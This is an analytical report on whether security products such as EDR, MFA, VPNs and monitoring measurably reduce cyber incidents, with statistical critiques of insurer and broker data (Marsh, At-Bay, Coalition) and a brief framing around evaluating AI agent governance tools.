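# Do Security Products Reduce Incidents? The Evidence, and How to Judge AI Agent Governance Tools

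## What it takes to show that a security product works

A security control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack on an organisation's computers and data. Some controls are settings or routines, such as installing software updates within a week or switching off unused services. Others are products. A firewall filters network traffic. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on laptops and servers that spots and stops malicious activity. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Managed detection and response (MDR) is an outside team that watches the alerts, usually day and night.

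Firms spend heavily on security products, but buyers can rarely see the quality of what they buy, and researchers know little about the return. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues found almost no earlier econometric evidence that investing in defences lowers a firm's chance of an attack. Policymakers also cannot compare measures by how much they improve security and reduce harm, according to *Counting the costs* (2025), a report by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

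The same gap now matters for AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, often in many steps without a person approving each one. Vendors sell products that list, restrict, check and record what agents do. Like firewall vendors, they promise fewer and smaller incidents, so buyers have to ask them the same questions.

This report distinguishes vendor assertions from outcome evidence. A vendor assertion is what a seller says its product achieves. Outcome evidence is data on whether users of a control have fewer or smaller incidents than they would without it.

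### Detection, deployment and losses

The question of whether a security product works can mean whether it detects attacks in a test, whether the firm has installed it everywhere and keeps it running, or whether firms that use it lose less.

Tests are the easiest evidence to produce. A laboratory launches known attacks and counts how many the product catches, but real attackers pick their own methods. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), Woods and Seymour's review of research on which controls work, discusses a paper exercise from 2019 that illustrates the problem. Of 200 software vulnerabilities drawn at random from a list of ten thousand, 137 could affect the exercise's four invented firms. A basic set of controls that the UK government recommends would have fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of those. Woods and Seymour do not accept that the controls are 98.5% effective, because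 the exercise assumed that firms install patches promptly, which they often fail to do. It also drew vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers exploit only about 5% of them and choose those for a good return on effort.

Deployment is harder to see from outside. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), a panel of forensic firms and law-enforcement partners who deal with ransomware warns that a firm may have MFA switched on but leave text-message codes or an old login method active, and attackers will take the easier path. The panel also warns that attackers increasingly disable EDR early in an intrusion. A firm in either position would truthfully answer "yes" when a questionnaire asks whether it has the control. Woods and Seymour concluded from their review that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one.

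The remaining measure is losses, which the buyer is paying to avoid. Woods and Seymour included only studies that used real systems facing real attackers and measured an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. They excluded work on whether an antivirus program recognises particular strains of malware. Eighteen studies qualified, eleven from industry and seven from universities.

A security score that rises when a firm follows the scorer's advice does not by itself show that incidents fell. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025), which evaluates a scoring framework of this kind, acknowledges the risk that improvement is "guaranteed by design", because the recommended actions directly change the score's inputs. The study therefore separately compared scores from before any changes with the incidents each organisation had observed. They matched fairly well, though the paper treats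 this as support for the direction of the link and not for a cause. Claims that a measure is "proven" can also lack outcome evidence. The *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) from Chubb, a large insurer, lists "AI governance", meaning an inventory of a firm's AI systems and audits of outside data handlers, among "proven" ways to reduce risk, but offers no comparison between firms that do this and firms that do not.

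### What to count, and how to compare

The share of firms reporting an incident varies greatly with the definition, which can cover anything from a suspicious email to a month without computers. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the British government's representative survey of businesses and charities, found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year. Only 19% had suffered a cyber crime, and only 3% had suffered one other than phishing (fraudulent messages that lure staff into clicking or replying). The crime figures are lower partly because DSIT tries to exclude attacks that software stopped, as it explains in the technical report. Gandal and colleagues used a looser definition in their Israeli survey, which asked whether a firm "had to handle" an attack, successful or not. Of the firms they analysed, 46% said yes, but only about a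 tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm.

Insurance records offer a stricter measure, because a claim is a policyholder's request for payment after a loss and so usually reflects an event that cost money. Claim frequency is the number of claims per 100 policies a year, and severity is the average cost per claim. A control may affect only one of these. Good backups, for instance, will not keep an intruder out, but they may reduce what the intrusion costs the policyholder.

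Severity figures from different insurers are hard to compare. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), from an American insurer that also sells MDR, gives an average of $221,000 for 2025. Coalition, another cyber insurer, gives $116,000. The two firms insure different customers, and At-Bay's figure includes an actuarial projection of the final cost of open cases.

The basic way to compare firms that use a control with firms that don't is relative risk, which is the incident rate among the users divided by the rate among the non-users. The numbers in this table are invented.

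| | Insurance claim in the year | No insurance claim | All firms | Rate per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the control | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 | 1.0 |
| Without the control | 120 | 5,880 | 6,000 | 2.0 |

The relative risk is 1.0 ÷ 2.0, or 0.5, so firms with the control have half the risk of firms without it. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and a value above 1 would mean that firms with the control have a higher risk. The absolute difference is one insurance claim per 100 firms a year. If the control caused the whole difference, and each avoided claim would have cost $116,000, Coalition's average loss, the control would save $1,160 per firm per year, which a buyer can compare with its price.

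### Why the comparison misleads

The condition in that last calculation is the hardest part to satisfy, because firms choose their own controls, and the firms that choose a product differ from those that do not.

Confounding occurs when a third factor leads to both the use of a control and the better (or worse) outcome. Woods and Seymour give an example from an industry study of ransomware victims, in which 69% of those with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. The more likely explanation is that firms with MFA run their IT better in general and have other means of recovery, since MFA itself has no obvious bearing on whether a firm can rebuild its systems after an attack.

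Differences between the firms that use a product and those that don't can also make the product look worse than it is. Suppose large firms have 5 insurance claims per 100 firms a year, small firms have 1, and large firms are more likely to buy the product. Of 1,000 firms with the product, 800 are large; of 1,000 without it, 200 are. If the product does nothing, its users will have 42 claims a year and the other firms 18. Even if it halves the risk, its users will still have 21. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's survey of research on cyber risk, found this pattern in the literature. Simple statistics link more security spending, and even installing updates, to more break-ins. Once researchers account for how exposed and how heavily targeted each firm is, better security is associated with fewer break-ins. But they can adjust only for factors that someone has recorded, and the skill of an IT team seldom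 is.

Reverse causation means that the incident leads to the purchase. A firm suffers a break-in, buys protection the next month, and then appears in a survey as a protected firm with an incident on its record. Gandal and colleagues ran into this problem. In their raw data, firms with more precautions reported more incidents, and the relationship reversed only when they used a statistical method (an instrumental variable) to deal with the unknown timing of the purchases. A study can avoid the problem by recording the controls first and counting the incidents afterwards, which a single survey that asks about both at once cannot do.

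Detection bias arises because firms that monitor more closely detect more of their incidents. In the British survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, against 42% of micro businesses, the smallest size class. Large firms probably do attract more attacks, but DSIT adds that small firms may miss some because their monitoring is weaker. This bias can make a monitoring product that reduces incidents appear to increase them. For example, a firm might have 100 intrusions a year and notice 40 of them. If it buys a product that prevents 30 intrusions and raises the share it notices to 80%, it will have 70 intrusions and record 56. Its incident log will show a 40% rise, although intrusions actually fell by 30%. Insurance claims are less affected by this bias, since a firm tends to notice when its money is gone or its systems are locked.

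The most common fault in industry reports is a missing denominator. At-Bay reports that 60% of the victims of Akira, the most active ransomware gang in its 2025 records, had a leading EDR product. Whether this reflects badly on EDR depends on how many of At-Bay's other customers had it, and At-Bay doesn't give that figure. If 80% of all its customers had EDR, the relative risk for those customers would be about 0.4, and EDR would look valuable. The relative risk would be 1 if 60% had it and 3.5 if only 30% did.

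NetDiligence's collection of 10,402 insurance claims has the same gap. It doesn't include the number of policies, so it can't show whether small or large firms run the greater risk. Firms with less than $2 billion in revenue account for 98% of the claims, but there are also far more small firms than large ones. Chubb, which does count policies, recorded roughly 10 claims per 100 policies in 2025 among American firms with revenue of $1 billion or more, and between 1 and 2 among those below $100 million.

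### Why rare events need large studies

A randomised trial would remove most of these problems because it assigns the security control by chance, so the two groups differ in nothing else on average. None of the eighteen studies in Woods and Seymour's review was randomised, partly because most firms get through most years without a costly breach.

Suppose that 1.5 firms in 100 have an insurance claim in a year and that a control halves this to 0.75. The standard formula for the number of firms needed in each group is

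n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the rate without the control and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means that it will detect a real halving four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.015 and p₂ = 0.0075, the first factor is 7.84, the bracket comes to 0.0222 and the squared difference to 0.00005625. The answer is about 3,100 firms in each group, followed for a year. Even then the verdict rests on some 46 insurance claims in one group and 23 in the other. For a control that cuts the risk by a quarter, which would still be well worth having, each group needs about 14,400.

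The assumed rate of 1.5 is realistic. Coalition, which has more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, recorded 1.54 claims per 100 policies in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). The *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, counts nearly 50,000 claims on 4.37 million U.S. policies in 2024, or about 1.1 per 100.

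How much it takes to show that a product works depends on which outcome the researcher chooses. The next table shows the formula's results for four published rates, assuming that the control halves each rate and that the published overall rate is the rate without the control.

| Outcome within a year | Rate | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack, UK businesses (DSIT) | 43% | about 70 |
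| Any insurance claim, firms with revenue above $100 million (Coalition) | 5.72% | about 780 |
| Any insurance claim, all policyholders (Coalition) | 1.54% | about 3,020 |
| Ransomware insurance claim, all policyholders (Coalition) | 0.32% | about 14,700 |

A single university department could run a study with seventy firms per group. But most of the incidents it counted would be phishing emails. DSIT found that the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, so the outcomes that are easy to study are mostly minor.

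The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that incidents at different firms are independent. At-Bay's 2025 records suggest they are not. The Akira gang alone accounted for more than 40% of the ransomware insurance claims, and 86% of its attacks hit firms with a SonicWall device. When one gang targets users of one manufacturer's devices, a hundred incidents provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones, and a study of that year may reflect the gang's choice of targets more than the effect of the controls. Insurers are among the few with enough policies to reach the necessary sample size, but they did not assign the controls at random, so their comparisons can still be confounded.

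### When nothing has happened yet

Vendors often report that no customer has suffered a breach. The strength of this evidence depends on how many customer-years it covers, meaning the years each customer has used the product, added together.

If an event has not occurred in n cases, its true rate may still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence, provided that n is above 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If the true yearly rate of incidents is p, the chance that n customers all get through the year unharmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5%, the usual threshold for calling a result unlikely, and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n for small rates.

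Two hundred customer-years without an incident are therefore consistent with a true rate of 1.5 per 100, about the rate at which ordinary insured firms make claims. One clean year across fifty customers is even weaker evidence, because fifty firms at that rate would have a 47% chance of a clean year even without the product.

At-Bay states that no customer of its MDR service had an insurance claim from Akira in 2025, but doesn't say how many customers the service has. At Coalition's rate of 0.32 ransomware insurance claims per 100 policies, At-Bay would need about 940 customer-years without any ransomware to show that its customers' risk was below the ordinary rate. For a single gang responsible for 40% of cases, it would need about 2,300 customer-years without an attack by that gang. At-Bay also advertises a "99.999% incident avoidance rate" for the service without saying what it is a percentage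 of. If it is a percentage of alerts, it describes detection and doesn't show whether the service reduces losses. If it is a percentage of customer-years, then by the rule of three At-Bay would need about 300,000 incident-free customer-years to support the claim, and its entire report draws on just over 100,000 policy-years.

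## A broker's questionnaires matched to insurance claims: the Marsh studies

Insurance brokers, who arrange policies between firms and insurers, learn a lot about their clients' security because insurers ask detailed questions before they offer cover. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), a study by Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the large broker Marsh, matches clients' answers with a year of insurance records to rank security controls. The data include clients that had no incident, so they provide the denominator for calculating incident rates, which At-Bay's and NetDiligence's figures on victims lack.

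### From answers to signal strength

Marsh's clients fill in a self-assessment with hundreds of questions. Most of the questions Marsh used allow only "yes" or "no", and it converted answers chosen from a menu to the same form. For example, it counted the answer to one question on device management as a yes only if the client chose "75% to 100%". The questionnaires came from American and Canadian clients, according to Computer Weekly.

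Marsh then looked up which firms had an event between November 2020 and November 2021. Its records include insurance claims that insurers paid and "notices of circumstances", in which a policyholder tells the insurer about something that could lead to a claim. The notices in these records caused no insured loss, so not every event was an insured loss. Across all industries, 9.6% of firms had an event. That is about six times Coalition's claim rate in 2025 but close to Chubb's rate for firms with revenue of $1 billion or more.

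For each question Marsh calculated a "signal strength":

signal strength = share of "no" firms with an event ÷ share of "yes" firms with an event

Signal strength is the reciprocal of relative risk, so a score of 2 equals a relative risk of 0.5. The next table gives the ten highest scores and the MFA results. Marsh published no adoption rates for MFA.

| What the firm said it does | Signal strength | Relative risk | Firms answering yes |
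|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools enforce and reapply secure settings | 5.58 | 0.18 | 96% |
| Manages administrator rights on staff computers with a dedicated tool | 2.92 | 0.34 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security (a forerunner of today's EDR) | 2.23 | 0.45 | 82% |
| Security monitoring with alert thresholds | 2.19 | 0.46 | 88% |
| Aims to patch high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 0.46 | 24% |
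| Sends staff test phishing emails at least yearly | 1.76 | 0.57 | 89% |
| Network intrusion detection or prevention | 1.67 | 0.60 | 88% |
| Aims to patch critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 0.64 | 53% |
| Opens email attachments in an isolated environment first | 1.56 | 0.64 | 75% |
| Monitoring that also runs day and night, with threat intelligence and incident response | 1.56 | 0.64 | 85% |
| MFA for all remote logins | 1.25 | 0.80 | – |
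| MFA for all administrator accounts | 0.85 | 1.18 | – |
| MFA for the most critical data or systems | 0.84 | 1.19 | – |
| All three MFA measures | 1.44 | 0.69 | – |

In its press release, Marsh McLennan (2023) announced a "direct link" between controls and reduced risk. The calculation behind it compares users of the controls with non-users, without adjusting for size, industry or anything else.

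### The 4% without hardening

Hardening means replacing weak default settings with secure ones on servers, applications and devices. Marsh asked whether a firm's configuration tools enforce such settings and restore them if they change. Since 96% of firms said yes, the score of 5.58 depends on the other 4%.

Marsh gives neither the number of firms nor a margin of error, but its figures allow a rough reconstruction. If the 9.6% event rate applies to the firms that answered this question, about 45% of firms without hardening had an event, against 8% of those with it. In a sample of 1,000 firms, that would be 18 of the 40 firms without hardening and 78 of the 960 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the signal strength would then run from about 3.7 to 8.3, or from about 3.1 to 9.8 with 500 firms. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference unless the sample was very small.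 It may have exaggerated hardening's lead, though, because Marsh picked the ten highest scores from a long list of questions, and the top scores in such a list are usually partly due to luck.

A bigger problem is that those 4% may differ from other firms in more than their lack of a configuration tool. Marsh's example of such a tool is group policy, a standard feature of Windows networks. A firm that answers "no" may have no central management of its computers, and if so, it probably also patches late and monitors little. The 5.58 may then mostly reflect the risk of having no working IT department, and buying a configuration tool would remove only part of that risk.

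Signal strength also doesn't reflect how many firms lack a control. Marsh calls hardening a key control to prioritise, but nearly all its clients already have it. If each control caused the whole difference in its row, which is a generous assumption, hardening would prevent about 16% of all events if every firm that lacks it adopted it. Managing administrator rights has barely half the signal strength of hardening, but on the same assumption it would prevent about 56%, because two-thirds of firms don't do it.

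Differences between industries could confound Marsh's results. In education 18.8% of organisations had an event, compared with 7.0% in manufacturing, and Marsh attributes education's high rate to weaker controls. Hardening can't explain it, because 95% of education organisations had it, slightly more than the 93% in retail and in professional services, where event rates were only 8.5% and 7.7%. Education did lag in endpoint security, at 63% against 82% overall. But schools and universities may also have more incidents because their networks are open and thousands of students connect their own devices. In that case, any control they tend to lack will look protective. Marsh doesn't give education's share of its clients, but if it were 15% and endpoint security had no effect, the difference between education and other industries would still give endpoint security a signal strength of about 1.2.

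Marsh also examined each control separately, and warns readers not to multiply the scores because firms tend to adopt controls together. Multiplying the top five gives 174, which would mean a firm with all five had less than 1% of the risk of a firm with none. Much of each score must therefore reflect the other controls, or whatever leads a firm to adopt them all. A regression that included every control, firm size and industry could have separated some of these influences, but Marsh didn't publish one.

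### Odd results for patching, monitoring and MFA

Software flaws carry a severity score from 0 to 10. "High" means 7.0 to 8.9 and "critical" means 9.0 or more. It seems odd that patching high-severity flaws within a week scored 2.19 while patching critical ones, which sounds more urgent, scored 1.57. The likely reason is that the two questions divide the firms at different points. A firm that aims to fix high-severity flaws in a week almost certainly aims to fix critical ones at least as fast. If so, the published figures imply three groups:

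| Patching target | Share of firms | Implied event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds within a week | 24% | 5.0% |
| Only critical flaws within a week | 29% | 9.7% |
| Neither within a week | 47% | 11.9% |

The event rate falls as the target gets stricter, as one would expect if fast patching works. This result also agrees with *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, which ranks patching speed second among all interventions, behind reducing the attack surface (the systems that an attacker can reach). But the event rate would follow the same pattern if the strictest quarter of firms were simply the best run. And Marsh asked for the firm's target, so a "yes" doesn't mean that the patches went in on time.

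The results for the two monitoring questions are harder to explain. Basic monitoring with alert thresholds scored 2.19, but a fuller service with 24-hour staffing and threat intelligence scored only 1.56. The basic version was in place at 88% of firms and the fuller one at 85%, so perhaps 3% had the basic version alone, which is too few to tell whether the extra features help.

The MFA results are the hardest to interpret. MFA on administrator accounts scored 0.85. Marsh describes a score below 1 as no discernible effect, but taken literally, 0.85 means that firms with this control had 18% more events than firms without it. MFA is unlikely to have caused the extra events. Large, heavily targeted firms may have adopted it first, or firms may have switched it on after an attack. Marsh doesn't say whether each client answered the questionnaire before or after its incident, so reverse causation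 remains possible. Whatever lowered a sensible control's score to 0.85 could also raise a useless one's to about 1.2, and the 1.25 for MFA on remote logins is barely above that. Studies that follow individual accounts test MFA much more directly.

Marsh concludes that MFA works only when a firm uses it broadly, citing the 1.44 for all three measures together. This fits the NetDiligence panel's warning about gaps in MFA, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. The third MFA question begins "In addition to the capabilities listed above". If firms read that literally, those that said yes had MFA in all three places, yet they had more events than those that said no. The 1.44 could then only come from a comparison with firms that had none of the three, and firms with partial MFA would have had the fewest events, the opposite of Marsh's conclusion. If firms instead answered each question separately,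 the figures could fit Marsh's conclusion. For example, firms that used MFA for critical data but not for remote logins may have had very high event rates. Marsh would have to publish the number of firms and events in each group to settle this.

### Did hardening drop out of the 2025 ranking?

In August 2025 Marsh McLennan released a second study, which compared self-assessments from thousands of organisations with insurance claims (Help Net Security, *Cybersecurity signals*, 2025). Marsh McLennan's press release of 27 August, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, ranked response planning as the fourth most effective control, behind EDR, monitoring and staff training. Hardening does not appear in the ranking, although it had come first by a wide margin two years earlier. Computer Weekly's *Incident response planning cuts the risk of claiming on cyber security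 insurance* repeated this ranking.

The omission seems to have been a mistake in the release. The version on Marsh McLennan's website puts response planning fifth and lists hardening first among the four controls ahead of it. A copy of the release on a Canadian insurance site, dated 1 September, already has this wording. Neither version mentions a correction. The subheading of Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) gives a third ranking, with response planning first. Anyone who cites the study for a "top four" without hardening is probably relying on the first release.

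Other changes in the ranking are real. Managing administrator rights came second in 2023 and fast patching shared fourth place, but neither is in the 2025 top five. Response planning is new to the list because the 2023 study didn't cover it. That study included nine of the twelve control categories that Marsh tracks. It left out response planning, backups and supplier risk because Marsh expected them to affect the severity of an event more than its frequency.

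The questions changed as well. Marsh updates them as threats evolve, according to Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*, and Computer Weekly cautions that the two years' results are not directly comparable. For example, the share of firms with a target for patching high-severity flaws rose from 24% to 89%, and for critical flaws from 53% to 89%. It seems unlikely that so many firms sped up so much in two years. The 2023 figures count only firms with a seven-day target, whereas the 2025 figures appear to count firms with any target. If the new ranking uses the looser question, it would no longer identify the firms that patch quickly, and patching would fall in the ranking even if it protected firms as well as before.

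Adoption also changed, with EDR rising from 82% to 91% of firms and the management of administrator rights falling from 35% to 27%. Risk & Insurance reports that MFA adoption is now between 90% and 100%. That leaves so few firms without MFA that a yes/no comparison has the same problem as it did for hardening.

Attackers' methods have changed since both studies. Marsh's clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Meredith Schnur, Marsh's cyber head for the U.S. and Canada, attributes a significant number of them to attackers who use AI to find weaknesses. Attackers now exploit old problems such as unpatched software much faster, so a seven-day patching target, which set the best quarter of firms apart in 2021,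 may offer less protection today.

### Smaller effects and the case for coverage

The effects Marsh reported in 2025 are much smaller than those at the top of the 2023 table. Firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event (a signal strength of 1.15). Firms with phishing-resistant MFA, which a fake login page cannot capture, had a 9% lower breach likelihood than firms with other MFA (a signal strength of 1.10). Both differences are smaller than the 18% difference for MFA on administrator accounts in 2023, which was in the wrong direction.

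These reductions are also hard to detect. A study would need about 8,200 firms in each group to reliably detect a 13% reduction, and about 17,500 to detect a 9% reduction, according to the sample-size formula in the first section and the 2021 event rate of 9.6%. A study of "thousands of organizations" may therefore be too small.

The finding on rehearsals is a useful check on the whole method, because a plan for the aftermath of a break-in shouldn't do much to stop the break-in. Marsh suggests that exercises expose gaps elsewhere and lead firms to fix them. A rehearsed team might also contain an intrusion before it becomes an insurance claim. But it is at least as likely that firms which hold exercises are better run in general. If good management can produce a 13% difference for a control with little direct effect on break-ins, it can contribute a similar amount to the scores of EDR, monitoring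 and training. (Randomised trials give a better test of phishing training.)

Marsh's result on EDR coverage is more convincing. Each additional 25 percentage points of laptops and workstations with EDR was associated with a further 10% drop in breach likelihood. Because the drop appeared at each step, the result does not depend on a few unusual firms without the product, as the hardening score does. Help Net Security adds that firms running EDR in blocking mode, where the software stops attacks instead of only raising alerts, did even better.

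Both findings fit what engineers know about intrusions. An attacker needs only one computer without EDR to get a foothold, and an overnight alert achieves little if nobody reads it. The findings also agree with Woods and Seymour's conclusion that implementation matters. Confounding remains possible, since a firm must know where all its computers are before it can cover them all with EDR, and that knowledge also helps with patching and hardening.

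If EDR did cause the whole effect, a firm that went from half to full coverage would cut its risk by 19%. At the 2021 event rate, that is roughly two fewer events a year per 100 firms. A firm that already pays for EDR may get this benefit by installing it on its remaining computers, without buying another product.

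## Firewalls, remote access and round-the-clock monitoring in insurers' records

Marsh ranked types of control, which doesn't help a firm decide whether to switch firewall brands. Some insurers, however, name specific products. They learn which ones their customers use by scanning their internet-facing systems, and they investigate their losses.

Most ransomware attacks in insurers' records begin with a remote access service, a system that lets staff reach the office network from outside. At-Bay found that 87% of its ransomware claims in 2025 began this way. Most of these services were virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt the connection between, say, a laptop at home and the firm's network. Attackers got in through VPNs in 38% of ransomware attacks in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

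These percentages appear to cover only attacks whose entry point investigators could identify. SonicWall, a firewall maker, supplied the device in 55% of the remote access cases. If the 87% applied to all ransomware cases, SonicWall's share of them would be 48%, but At-Bay (2026) put it at 27% in its press release and one in three in the report itself. The figures are consistent if investigators found the entry point in roughly 55% to 70% of cases.

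Overall ransomware frequency rose by 19% over the same two years, so ransomware through VPNs became about 2.3 times as frequent, if the unexplained cases resemble the rest. The closing of other routes would therefore not fully explain VPNs' rising share, though email started none of At-Bay's ransomware cases in 2025. VPNs were also the compromised technology in 59% of Coalition's confirmed cases that year, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). Lauren Winchester of the insurer Travelers said in an interview for Hinton's *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* (2026) that vulnerable VPNs still gave attackers a way in.

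### How a protective device lets attackers in

Many firms run their VPN and firewall on the same device, which Coalition calls a perimeter security appliance. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that VPNs ranked first and firewalls fourth among the technologies attackers exploited to get in during 2024.

A remote-access device has to show a login page to the whole internet so that staff can connect from anywhere. Attackers scan for these pages, then try stolen passwords or exploit a flaw in the device's software. Fudzilla explains that the device is a good place to start an attack because it holds privileged logins, isn't covered by endpoint protection, and rarely sends data to the firm's central logs. From there the attackers move to other computers and eventually encrypt them.

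Akira's 2025 campaign followed this path. The gang, which lets other criminals use its ransomware, began to concentrate on SonicWall devices in July. Many of its attacks reached encryption within minutes or hours, instead of the more common days or weeks. Ransomware frequency in At-Bay's records was 53% higher in the second half of the year than in the first.

At-Bay doesn't say what share of its customers own a SonicWall device, but the missing figure hardly matters because 86% of Akira's attacks hit firms that do. If 20% of customers own one, owners were about 25 times as likely as other customers to suffer an Akira attack. If half do, owners were about six times as likely. Owners would have had no higher risk only if at least 86% of all customers owned one.

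Blame is harder to assign. SonicWall attributed attacks on its newer firewalls to unpatched systems and poor password practice, according to *Global Surge of VPN Exploits*, a blog post by its competitor WatchGuard. Some customers had reused old passwords when they moved to the new model. But SonicWall also had a security failure of its own. SC Media's *Cyberattacks on legacy firewalls continue. What security teams can do* describes a September 2025 attack on its customer accounts that exposed firewall backup files. One customer, Marquis, is suing SonicWall for negligence after a ransomware attack exposed data on 672,000 people, TechRadar reports. The cause matters to a buyer because a new brand may solve the problem if the product is at fault, but a firm that neglected its old device will probably neglect the new one too.

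A security product can also cause losses without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, which makes a widely used EDR product, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, a firm that models such losses for insurers, estimated the direct cost to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. EDR needs deep access to the operating system to stop attacks, and that access let one bad file crash the computer. Because every customer receives such updates at about the same time, years without trouble at thousands of firms provide little evidence about this risk.

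### Which VPN brands carry more risk

At-Bay's 2025 rankings compare brands by the rate of ransomware among their users, which can't be calculated from the SonicWall figures because they don't include the number of users. Firms with a Cisco or Citrix VPN were 6.8 times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as firms with no detectable VPN, according to At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*. Briefly's *Next-gen firewalls, VPNs can increase security risks*, a summary of coverage in The Register, gives ratios of 5.8 for SonicWall, 5.5 for Palo Alto and 5.3 for Fortinet. The data cover about 40,000 American customers from January 2024 to March 2025. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools could still leave you at risk of attack* reports that At-Bay adjusted for how common each product is.

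That adjustment doesn't account for firm size, which affects both what firms buy and their risk of ransomware. In 2024 At-Bay's largest customers had about 5.5 times the ransomware frequency of its smallest. In an invented example, half of VPN owners are small firms, 30% are medium and 20% are large, while other firms are 90% small, 8% medium and 2% large. Size alone would then make ransomware about 2.2 times as frequent among the owners, and adjusting for it would shrink the ratio of 6.8 to about 3. Size probably explains part of the gap, but it could explain all of the Cisco and Citrix figure only if the difference in risk between owners and other firms due to size were even larger than the difference between At-Bay's largest and smallest customers.

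The ranking of brands is less reliable than the gap between VPN owners and everyone else. In 2025 SonicWall accounted for 55% of At-Bay's remote access ransomware cases and Fortinet for 17%, while Cisco and Citrix were not among the four brands At-Bay listed separately. A firm that had replaced its Cisco device with a SonicWall because of earlier rankings would have switched to a brand that Akira was attacking. Coalition's 2025 list has SonicWall first, then Fortinet, Cisco, Citrix and Palo Alto, but it ranks vendors by how often attackers targeted them, so popular brands come higher.

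At-Bay advises firms to replace on-premises VPN devices with remote access that a provider runs in the cloud. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) reports that firms with on-premises VPNs were 3.7 times as likely to suffer ransomware as firms with a cloud VPN or no VPN. Firms with no VPN may have few remote staff and little for an attacker to reach, so the figure doesn't show how much a firm would reduce its ransomware risk by moving to a cloud VPN.

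Still, the advice could plausibly help, because a cloud provider installs updates for all its customers. Adam Tyra, who advises At-Bay's customers on security, told Techzine that Cisco's and Citrix's products aren't necessarily at fault. Many firms install these complex devices correctly and then fail to maintain them.

Coalition's findings were similar. Firms whose VPN login page was open to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident as firms without such a page. Firms with exposed remote desktop software, which lets someone control a computer from a distance, were three to eight times as likely to have one. Coalition researcher Daniel Woods said on a podcast, summarised in Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, that firms with an exposed Cisco ASA, a common firewall, were five times as likely to make an insurance claim.

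### Cloud and on-premises email

Woods also found significantly lower risk among firms with cloud email than among those that run their own mail servers. At-Bay's older figures suggest that the choice of provider matters more. In 2023, firms with Microsoft Exchange, which many run on their own servers, had 55% more email incidents than average, according to *Email-driven cyber claims rose nearly 25% in 2023*, an insurance news story reposted by Mohave County. Users of Google Workspace, a cloud service, had 54% fewer than average and a third as many as users of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's cloud service. That would put Microsoft 365 roughly 38% above average, much closer to Exchange than to Google.

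Google's advantage then shrank. In 2024 the rate for its users was 29% below average and the rate for Microsoft 365 users was 13% above, which put Google's relative risk at 0.63, up from about 0.33 a year earlier. The rate had tripled for Google users and risen by 65% for Microsoft 365 users.

Woods suggests that Google does better because it includes email filtering that Microsoft sells as an extra. A larger share of Google's customers may also be small technology firms, which would explain some of its advantage. In At-Bay's data, technology firms had the lowest rate of email insurance claims of any industry, a third of the rate in manufacturing, and firms with revenue of $100 million to $500 million had more than three times the rate of those below $25 million.

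### Did EDR fail against Akira?

Because 60% of Akira's victims had leading EDR, At-Bay concludes in a press release that "having endpoint security isn't enough". The table uses an invented insurer with 10,000 customers, 100 of them Akira victims, to show how much this conclusion depends on the share of all customers with such EDR.

| Customers with leading EDR | Attacks per 100 firms with it | Attacks per 100 firms without it | Relative risk |
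|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| 91% | 0.66 | 4.44 | 0.15 |

The relative risk is 1.5 × (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the share of customers with leading EDR and 1.5 is the ratio of victims with leading EDR to victims without it (60 to 40). The 91% in the last row is the adoption rate that Marsh found among its clients in 2025. At-Bay's customers are mostly smaller, so their rate is probably lower. But even at 80%, the statistic that At-Bay presents as a warning about EDR would mean that customers with leading EDR had a lower risk than those without it.

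At-Bay could supply the missing number, since it collects data on its customers when they apply for insurance and during the policy year. It would have to check what they report, though. In 2023 more than 90% of its customers said they had offline backups, but only about one in four of them managed to recover using those backups after an incident, according to At-Bay's *The 2025 InsurSec Report* (2025).

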